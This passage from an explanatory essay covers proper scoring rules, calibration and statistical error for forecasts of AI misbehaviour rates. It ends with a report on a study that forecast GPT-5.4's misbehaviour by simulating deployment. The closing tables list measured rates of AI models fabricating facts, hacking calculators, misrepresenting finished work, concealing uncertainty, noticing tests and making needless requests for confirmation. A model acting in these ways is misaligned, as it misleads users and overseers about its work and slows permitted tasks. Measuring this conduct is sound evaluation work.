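q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

If *q* is 10 per cent, the expected absolute error is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0. The developer expects an error of 0.18 for an honest report and 0.10 for claiming that the event cannot happen. Anyone who believes that a behaviour has less than an even chance does best by reporting zero, so absolute error would reward developers for denying nearly every risk.

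Absolute error favours the median of what the forecaster expects, whereas squared error favours the mean. For an event that probably won't happen, the median outcome is "no", so absolute error rewards a forecast of 0%. The same problem arises when people forecast quantities. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean, a pessimist always said 0.05, and an optimist always said 5. The statistician won easily on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast.

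The statistician lost those contests only because nobody had said how the forecasts would be scored. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge choose the best number for each score, that forecaster won or tied every time. He concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either announce the score beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median.

### The log score

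The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Again lower is better. The expected score is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected log score has slope (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)] in *p*. The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected score is lowest only at *p* = *q*, which makes the log score strictly proper too.

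Both scores therefore reward honest forecasts, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 25 per cent, because 0 is closer than 25 to the true 10 per cent. Jewson finds this absurd, because the forecast of zero rules out a fairly common event, while the other only overstates its probability. The log score reverses the ranking, and Jewson recommends that meteorologists stop using the Brier score.

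Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition, but the example suggests that the Brier score is a poor guide when the event is rare and every available forecast is somewhat wrong, as is usual with AI misbehaviour. The example does not show that either score rewards dishonesty, because the correct forecast of 10 per cent still beats the other two on both scores.

### Rare behaviours

If a model misbehaves in one reply in 1,000 and its developer forecast one in 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 100. This error makes the expected Brier score only about 0.1 per cent worse than that of a correct forecast (0.0010000 instead of 0.0009990). It makes the expected log score 46 per cent worse (0.0115 instead of 0.0079).

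With a million replies, even the tiny difference in Brier scores would be enough to identify the better forecast, but it becomes a problem when the developer averages scores over several behaviours. If the model also shows a harmless habit in 25 per cent of replies, and the developer forecast 20 per cent, the Brier score penalises this modest error about 2,500 times as heavily as the hundredfold error about the rare behaviour, while the log score penalises it only about twice as heavily. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, warns that the Brier score tends to favour naive systems when categories are rare, and suggests the log score where missing a rare event matters.

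The difference is easier to understand in terms of decisions. Someone who can pay £1 for a precaution against a £10,000 loss should do so if the probability of the loss is above one in 10,000, which is their *decision threshold*. If the true probability were one in 1,000, a forecast of one in 100,000 would lead them to skip the precaution when they should take it. The same forecast would do no harm to someone whose threshold was 20 per cent, because they would not act at either probability.

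Every proper score for yes-or-no events is equivalent to adding up the losses from such mistakes over all possible thresholds, with weights that depend on the score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes this result, which is mostly due to the statistician Mark Schervish. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Those between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 make up less than a thousandth of the whole range, so mistakes there barely affect the score. The log score weights a threshold *c* by 1 ÷ [c(1 − c)], which is very large near 0 and 1. It gives that same narrow range about twice the weight of all the thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain why the two scores can rank methods of combining forecasts differently.

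### When a forecast of zero fails

A forecast of zero probability gets an infinite log score if the event happens even once. This is defensible, since the developer said the event was impossible, but it also means one careless zero outweighs any number of excellent forecasts. For example, if the developer forecasts that a grader will find no cases in a million replies, and the grader wrongly flags one, the developer's average score is infinite.

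Developers can end up forecasting zero without meaning to. If they test a model on 100,000 conversations and see no cases of some behaviour, the rate in the test is zero, but nobody should conclude that it will never happen. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which means adding a small amount to the counts before turning them into a rate. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing for their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour. For *K* cases in *N* conversations, the smoothed rate is:

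(K + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

With no cases in 100,000 conversations, Jeffreys smoothing gives about 0.5 per 100,000. An older method, Laplace smoothing, uses (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2) and gives about 1 per 100,000. Each formula averages the rates that remain plausible after the test, given a particular assumption about which rates were plausible before it. Williams and colleagues chose Jeffreys smoothing because it adds half as much to the data as Laplace smoothing does.

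The choice of adjustment has little effect when there are many cases, but can decide the result when there are none. The Laplace forecast scores better if three cases turn up in the next 100,000 conversations, and the Jeffreys forecast scores better if none do. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of people who forecast world events, used the Brier score partly because forecasters often answered 0 or 100 per cent and there was no clearly right way to adjust those answers for a log score. A developer who fixes the adjustment beforehand can't be accused of choosing it to suit the result, but it may still be the wrong adjustment.

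Smoothing also cannot make up for a small test. If a test finds no cases in 100 conversations, the Jeffreys rate is about 495 per 100,000, but that figure comes almost entirely from the formula. Williams and colleagues met a version of this problem with extremism, where OpenAI's difficult prompts had produced no failures in any of three earlier models. The researchers wanted to relate the logarithm of the failure rate on those prompts to the logarithm of the rate in ordinary use, and because zero has no logarithm, they had to smooth the rate first.

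### Scoring a whole distribution

A developer who forecasts a rate may also want credit for saying how uncertain the forecast is. The coding-agent forecast gave a 90 per cent probability that the rate of unauthorised deletions would be between 2 and 6 per 100,000 sessions. Scored as a yes-or-no event, this forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the rate falls in the range and 0.81 if it does not. But the developer chose the range, and could almost guarantee a good score by giving a 99.9 per cent probability to a range of 0 to 1,000.

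Gneiting and Raftery's *interval score* deals with this by penalising the width of the range, with a further penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90 per cent range, the further penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. The range of 2 to 6 scores 4 if the rate is 5, but 64 if the rate is 9.

Some penalties for uncertainty reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the example of adding the forecaster's stated variance, a measure of spread, to the squared error of the forecast mean. Forecasters can then minimise their penalty by claiming a variance of zero, meaning complete certainty, however uncertain they are.

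If the developer gives a probability for every possible rate, the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, can judge the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the rate will be *x* or lower, and let *y* be the rate that occurs. The score is:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

Here 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if the rate turned out to be *x* or lower, and 0 otherwise. For each *x*, the expression in the integral is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast that the rate will be at most *x*. The CRPS adds up these scores over every *x*. It is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean.

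As a small example, let the developer give a 25 per cent chance to a rate of 2 per 100,000, 50 per cent to 4 and 25 per cent to 6. The observed rate is 5. The contributions are then:

- from 2 to 4, 0.25² × 2 = 0.125
- from 4 to 5, 0.75² × 1 = 0.5625
- from 5 to 6, (0.75 − 1)² × 1 = 0.0625

The total is 0.75 cases per 100,000. If the developer had forecast 4 with certainty, the CRPS would have been 1, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. This makes it easy to compare a developer who gives a distribution with one who gives only a number.

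The CRPS also rewards forecasts for being close. The log score would be infinite in this example, since the developer gave zero probability to a rate of 5. But the CRPS measures distance in cases, so a forecast of 1 followed by a rate of 10 is penalised less than a forecast of 100 followed by 110. A developer who cares more about the ratio between forecast and outcome can apply the CRPS to the logarithm of the rate, after replacing any zeros with a smoothed value.

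### The general result

There are infinitely many other proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery proved that a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, which is one whose graph never bends downwards. They count higher scores as better. For a yes-or-no event, with *y* equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if not, every proper score has the form:

S(p, y) = G(p) + (y − p)G′(p)

*G* is the convex function and G′(p) is its slope at *p*. The right-hand side is the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. If the forecaster believes *q*, the expected score is the height of this line at *q*. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the forecaster can expect at most G(q), the height of the curve at *q*, and reporting *q* achieves this. Setting *G* to −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and setting it to p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score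 in the same way.

The theorem tells a developer which scores to avoid, but leaves the choice among the proper ones open.

### Choosing before the outcomes are known

Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, so the developer should choose one when it sets the definitions, before anyone sees the outcomes. The score should suit the form of the forecast and give the most weight to the probabilities at which someone will have to make a decision.

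The Brier score suits a fairly common behaviour, where people might act at any probability, and is easy to explain. The log score is better for a rare behaviour, where it matters whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The CRPS is usually the most practical choice for a distribution of rates. If everyone who will use the forecast has a threshold in a known range, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the costs over only that range.

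The developer also has to decide how to combine scores for several behaviours. Even the log score gives more weight to common behaviours. The penalty for forecasting a tenth of the true rate is about 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies as for one that occurs in 1, although the rarer behaviour might be far more dangerous. The registration also needs to include any weights for severity.

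Williams and colleagues cared mainly about the factor by which a forecast was wrong, and they reported those factors separately. But they registered the log score for their main statistical tests because it follows directly from how cases turn up in a random sample. They kept the same scoring rule when they revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release.

The developer of the coding agent could add a few lines to the forecast registered on 20 January:

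> Our mean estimate is 4 deletions per 100,000 sessions. We will score it by the average log score per session, using the count the reviewers confirm. The baseline forecast is the rate for version 2 in December, after adding half a case to the count and one session to the total. We may publish other scores, but we will use only this one to judge whether we beat the baseline.

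## Reading the record: calibration, resolution and skill

A Brier score of 0.04 could come from a skilled forecaster or from one who knows only the agent's overall failure rate. If an agent fails in one session in 25, anyone who forecasts 4 per cent every time will score about 0.04. To tell the two forecasters apart, the developer has to check the individual forecasts for calibration and resolution, either of which can occur without the other. Forecasts are well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as forecast, so that failures follow about 10 per cent of the 10 per cent forecasts. They have *resolution* if they separate the cases in which failure is likely from those in which it is not.

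### Splitting the Brier score

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the developer puts all the cases with the same forecast probability into one group. Group *k* has nₖ of the N cases, fₖ is its forecast probability, oₖ is the share of its cases in which the event happened, and ō is the base rate over the whole record. Then:

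- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", but the reliability term measures how far the forecasts fall short of calibration, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets zero. The formula subtracts resolution because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when the base rate is 50 per cent.

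As an invented example, a developer forecasts whether a coding agent will fail in each of 10,000 sessions, and gives one of three probabilities according to the kind of task:

| Task | Forecast | Sessions | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 1% | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Large changes | 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| Database changes | 40% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 4.3% on average | 10,000 | 460 | 4.6% |

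The terms are:

- reliability = 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.15 × 0² + 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.00058
- resolution = 0.8 × 0.026² + 0.15 × 0.054² + 0.05 × 0.254² = 0.00420
- uncertainty = 0.046 × 0.954 = 0.04388

The Brier score is therefore 0.00058 − 0.00420 + 0.04388 = 0.04026. By far the largest term is uncertainty, which the developer could not control. For this reason Laurence Wilson of Environment Canada warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples (Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*). A forecaster with the same skill would get a better score on an agent that failed less often.

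*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms from three Brier scores. The forecasts as issued score 0.04026. Replacing each forecast with the rate observed in its group (2, 10 or 30 per cent) lowers the score to 0.03968, and this improvement of 0.00058 is the reliability term. Forecasting the base rate of 4.6 per cent for every session scores 0.04388, which is 0.00420 worse than the corrected forecasts. This difference is the resolution term. A developer can do the same subtractions with the log score.

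The base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every task a 4.6 per cent chance of failure and exactly 4.6 per cent of tasks fail. But it has zero resolution, so someone about to change a database gets the same warning as someone correcting a spelling mistake, although the database change is 15 times as likely to go wrong. The forecast could still help a manager who only needs to know how many failures to expect.

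The earlier forecast of 4 unauthorised deletions per 100,000 sessions is of this kind, since it gives every session the same probability. Even if it is accurate, it cannot help a user decide which sessions to supervise. For that, the developer would have to publish separate rates for different tasks or groups of customers.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the forecast probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Forecasts without resolution lie along a horizontal line at the base rate. The "no-skill" line runs halfway between these two lines and marks where a group's miscalibration cancels out its resolution. Wilson also recommends showing how many forecasts each point represents.

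In the example, the point for small edits is just above the diagonal, at a forecast of 1 per cent and an observed rate of 2 per cent. The point for large changes is on the diagonal, at 10 per cent. The point for database changes is well below the diagonal, at a forecast of 40 per cent and an observed rate of 30 per cent, but still above the no-skill line, which is at 22.3 per cent for that forecast. The forecasts for all three groups therefore improve on the base-rate forecast.

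On axes that run from 0 to 100 per cent, the error at 40 per cent is easy to see, but the point for small edits seems to touch the diagonal. Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, would show clearly that small edits failed twice as often as forecast. The average forecast hides both errors because they partly cancel. Small edits had 80 more failures than forecast and database changes had 50 fewer, so the developer expected 430 failures in all and got 460.

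### What to repair first

The developer should start with the 1 per cent forecasts. They cover 8,000 sessions, and they would mislead anyone who makes a backup only when the risk is above, say, 1.5 per cent. The 40 per cent forecasts mostly lead people to take more care than they need to. Ranking the faults by the Brier score would reverse this order, because the database changes account for 86 per cent of its reliability term. With the log score, the small edits account for about three-quarters of the miscalibration. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) recommends using measures of calibration alongside the overall score, and here they reveal a fault that carries little weight in the Brier score.

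Zhu and Ebert point out that forecasters can in principle always correct reliability statistically, by adjusting the stated probabilities to match the record, but cannot improve resolution that way. In an exercise set by Wilson, forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, scored slightly worse than the base rate because their reliability term (0.063) was larger than their resolution (0.060). With perfect calibration, the same forecasts would have scored about a quarter lower than the base rate, where lower is better.

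*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that such calculations overestimate what recalibration could achieve. This happens because they use the same outcomes to correct the forecasts and to score them. The developer should therefore work out the correction on one month's sessions and test it on the next month's.

After that, the developer has to look for new information. More than a third of the failures happened during small edits, and the forecasts don't distinguish the small edits that failed from the ones that succeeded. Suppose 100 of those 160 failures came from 1,000 edits in an unusual programming language. Separate forecasts for those edits would raise the resolution by 0.00073, more than the developer could gain by correcting every probability in the table.

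### Skill against a baseline

A *skill score* is the fraction by which a forecast improves on a baseline forecast's score:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, zero for forecasts that only match the baseline and negative for worse ones. The developer's skill against the base rate is 1 − 0.04026 ÷ 0.04388, or about 8 per cent. Perfect calibration would raise it to nearly 10 per cent.

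This comparison is slightly unfair to the developer, because nobody knew beforehand that the base rate would be 4.6 per cent. If the long-run average before the forecast had been 3 per cent, the skill against that average would have been 8.8 per cent.

Meteorologists use two standard baselines, the long-run average (*climatology*) and "same as last time" (*persistence*). Persistence does well over short gaps because a wet morning is often followed by a wet afternoon. Climatology is the better baseline for a fortnight ahead, because today's rain is little help in predicting the weather that far out.

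AI models have no stable climate to average over. A long-run average would include older models with different training and different users, so a new forecast might beat it easily. Persistence, which assumes that the previous model's rate will continue, is usually harder to beat, because most failure rates will hardly change when a developer alters only part of a model's training and people keep using it for much the same work. Williams and colleagues therefore used the previous model's rate as a baseline for OpenAI's forecasts.

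Professional weather forecasters sometimes lose to persistence too. Eric Floehr, whose company ForecastWatch scores commercial weather forecasts, reports in *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark* (Meteorological Technology International) that persistence beat providers on some elements, particularly wind. ForecastWatch therefore had to give up its idea of using persistence as the bottom of its scale.

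A developer whose forecasts fail to beat persistence on average may still be good at predicting changes. Picking out the behaviours that changed most would be a misleading way to show this, since persistence is bound to do badly on those. Before release, the developer should name the behaviours it expects to change, and it should score its forecasts for them separately.

### How well calibrated are weather forecasters?

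Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that US weather forecasters could state probabilities reliably. The results of later work with far more data are more mixed.

Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations, which they collected from the channel's website over 14 months. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40 and 90 per cent, but low forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. The channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for later the same day on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5 per cent of them.

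Bickel and Kim suspected the editing software. The channel's meteorologists changed a description such as "partly cloudy", and a program then adjusted the probability to fit, apparently treating all chances below 30 per cent as much the same. It rained in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so a 50 per cent forecast was quite informative, but the channel avoided such forecasts because it thought people would take them as an admission of ignorance.

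In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared 12.8 million forecasts from three providers, covering 734 stations over two years. About 1.4 million came from the National Weather Service. Measured against the average frequency of rain in the record, the service's skill from October to March was 47 per cent one day ahead, 41 per cent two days ahead and 33 per cent three days ahead. From April to September it was 36, 30 and 22 per cent.

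To judge calibration, Bickel and colleagues calculated a range around each forecast probability that should contain the observed frequency of rain 99 per cent of the time if the forecasts were well calibrated. For most of the service's probabilities, the observed frequency fell outside this range. Among next-day forecasts for the warmer months, it fell inside only for those of 10 and 90 per cent. It generally rained more often than the service forecast. In the warmer months, forecasts made three days ahead averaged 15.8 per cent, but it rained 21.9 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the service did not display chances of zero or most chances of 10 per cent, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero.

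The test was also very strict. With 30,000 forecasts of 20 per cent, the range extends only 0.6 percentage points either side, so forecasts could fail because of an error few users would notice. Bickel and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were independent, but acknowledge that they were not and that the proper ranges would be wider. In any case, miscalibration reduced the service's skill only slightly, since its resolution was roughly ten times as large as its reliability term.

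As forecasters looked further ahead, they mainly lost resolution. CAWCR gives a smaller example of the same pattern:

| Rain forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 19% |
| 48 hours ahead | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.178 | 5% |

A forecaster who knows less about the day after tomorrow than about tomorrow can stay calibrated by making the later forecasts closer to the average. An AI developer who has to forecast far ahead can do the same.

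An AI developer will have far fewer forecasts to check, though. If it publishes 90 per cent ranges for 20 behaviours, about 18 of the observed rates should fall inside them. If the behaviours are independent, a well-calibrated developer would get 14 or fewer only about once in 90 releases, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence. But if one change to the product altered several behaviours at once, the misses might all come from a single mistake.

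### How far to trust a count

The outcomes themselves are uncertain, because another month with the same agent would produce a different number of failures. If failures are rare and independent, a count of K has a typical random error of about √K, so its relative error is about 1/√K. That is 50 per cent for 4 failures, 20 per cent for 25 and 10 per cent for 100. The number of sessions hardly matters. A hundred failures in ten million sessions give as precise a rate, in relative terms, as a hundred in ten thousand. (The rule breaks down at zero failures, which need other methods.)

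This helps to explain why persistence, the forecast of "same as last month", is hard to beat. Suppose users of version 2 of an agent had 100 failures last month, so the measured failure rate is typically within 10 per cent of the true one. Before releasing version 3, the developer runs a test that finds 16 failures, which gives an estimated rate with a typical error of 25 per cent. Even if the test reproduces ordinary use perfectly, it will on average beat persistence only when the true rate has changed by more than about 23 per cent.

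The 1/√K rule is too optimistic when failures are related. Evaluators often give a model the same prompt several times, and a model that fails once is likely to fail again. For *n* answers in clusters of *m*, where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 10,000 answers give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. A *standard error* is the typical random error of an estimate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluators, cites work by Miller (2024) in which standard errors that allow for clusters are more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to discarding eight-ninths of the data.

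Shared causes have the same effect in ordinary use. A faulty update to a popular tool may make an agent fail for hundreds of people on the same afternoon. If the 10,000 sessions in the example came in clusters of ten, with every session in a cluster having the same outcome, the 99 per cent range around the 40 per cent forecast would widen from 34–46 to 22–58. The observed 30 per cent would then not be evidence of miscalibration. The observed 2 per cent among small edits would be near the edge of its range, which is another reason to look at that group first.

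Some errors do not shrink when the evaluator adds more questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that the usual error bars leave out variation from prompt wording, the model's randomness setting and the choice of grader. More data can make matters worse, because the error bars narrow around an estimate that is still off by the same amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, a stated 95 per cent interval would contain the true value only about 57 to 76 per cent of the time.

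### Pairing and resampling

When a developer compares two versions, giving both the same prompts removes much of the noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for this *paired* comparison, where *d* is the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt:

standard error = √(Var(d) ÷ n)

Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, the old version fails on 100, the new version fails on 130, and both fail on 80. If the developer treats the results as two separate samples, the difference of 30 has a standard error of about 15, so the result is borderline. In a paired comparison, the 80 shared failures cancel out, leaving 20 prompts where only the old version fails and 50 where only the new one does. The standard error is then √70, or about 8, and the new version is fairly clearly worse. The same method can compare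 a forecast with its baseline, using the difference between their scores in each session.

For clustered records, the developer can use *block resampling*:

1. Divide the record into blocks of related cases, such as all the sessions from one customer.
2. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original record.
3. Calculate the skill score for the new record.
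4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this approach by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. Developers could easily adopt this check.

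Block resampling needs a reasonable number of blocks, and a month has only four weeks, so resampling weeks would give a very rough answer. Resampling also cannot account for a cause that affected the whole month, such as a change in the agent's standing instructions on the first day. Estimating how much such changes matter would require data from more months.

### Current guidance for AI evaluations

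*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is its performance on the whole population of similar questions, and it has wider error bars because the benchmark contains only some of them. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Behaviour forecasts are about sessions that have not happened yet, so they need the wider error bars.

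Keller and colleagues also applied statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report* summarises the work and describes two sets of tasks on which the language models averaged about 83 per cent. On questions about simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more. An evaluator with money for another 1,000 answers would therefore gain more from new questions about tables than from repeating the old ones, while repeats would be more useful for the fallacies.

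There is less official guidance on how often models misbehave. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to check whether a test has enough questions to detect the differences they care about. But it deals mainly with what models can do, and covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way.

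## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in its GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues carried out most of the procedure described so far. They defined 20 kinds of misbehaviour, registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show each one in ChatGPT, and counted the cases after release. They also worked out what the same method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which outcome data already existed. They used about 1.3 million conversations in total, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March 2026.

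### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
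4. The researchers add anything important to their list, fix the grader's instructions, and count the replies that the grader flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample resembles ordinary use, the flagged share can serve directly as a forecast. The researchers also don't have to write new prompts for each behaviour, and they can cover rarer behaviours by generating more replies. The main compromise is that the earlier turns of each conversation took place with the old model. The new model adds only one reply, and the researchers can't see how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

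### The hypotheses and the baselines

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates better than "same as GPT-5.2" does.
- It forecasts them better than estimates from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" do.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies or more.

Challenging Prompts are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI already used them in launch decisions. They cover nine of the 20 categories. The researchers used the logarithmic relationship described earlier to convert failure rates on these prompts into failure rates in use, fitting a separate straight line for each category.

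Each line is based on only three earlier models, so this baseline is not very hard to beat. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the rate in use was 11.4.

For the first two hypotheses, the researchers scored each forecast by its average log score per reply, then averaged the difference from the baseline over the categories. They tested the result by flipping the signs of these differences, because if the simulation had no advantage, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either forecast. The test goes through every combination of plus and minus signs (512 for nine categories), and the p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does.

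### Three versions of the forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. People had been using the model for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the April forecasts were outcome-blinded. They came too late to inform the release. The team did not change the categories, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the score or the tests.

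After looking at the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and correcting them strengthened that baseline. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table gives the results for all three versions. Each score difference is the difference in log score over 100,000 replies, averaged over the categories. A negative difference means the simulation scored better.

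| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | +4.8, better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | −5.8, better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, outcome-blinded | −7.8, better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | −9.2, better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected | +3.2, better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | −6.1, better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The final figures do not support the first hypothesis. They narrowly favour the second, but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release, and they did not clearly beat either baseline.

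The copying error reversed the result for fabricated facts. The simulation appeared to do better by about 122 points per 100,000 replies with the wrong figure of 74, but did worse by about 100 with the correct one. Averaged over 20 categories, this 221-point difference explains the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2. The researchers reported the mistake even though it had made their method look better.

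### Directions and sizes

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with Challenging Prompts over all three releases, using the categories that both covered. When the rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 per cent of changes this large.

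Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, neither much better than chance.

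The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test, and the gap was already large for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

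OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 whether the forecast came from the simulation or from GPT-5.2's rates.

### Why the previous model's rates were hard to beat

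These are the final figures for all 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and a negative score difference again favours the simulation.

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
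| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
| Misrepresents finished work | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 | +0.9 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | −0.01 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 | −0.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
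| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 | −0.8 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 | −1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Mentions being tested | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 | −4.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
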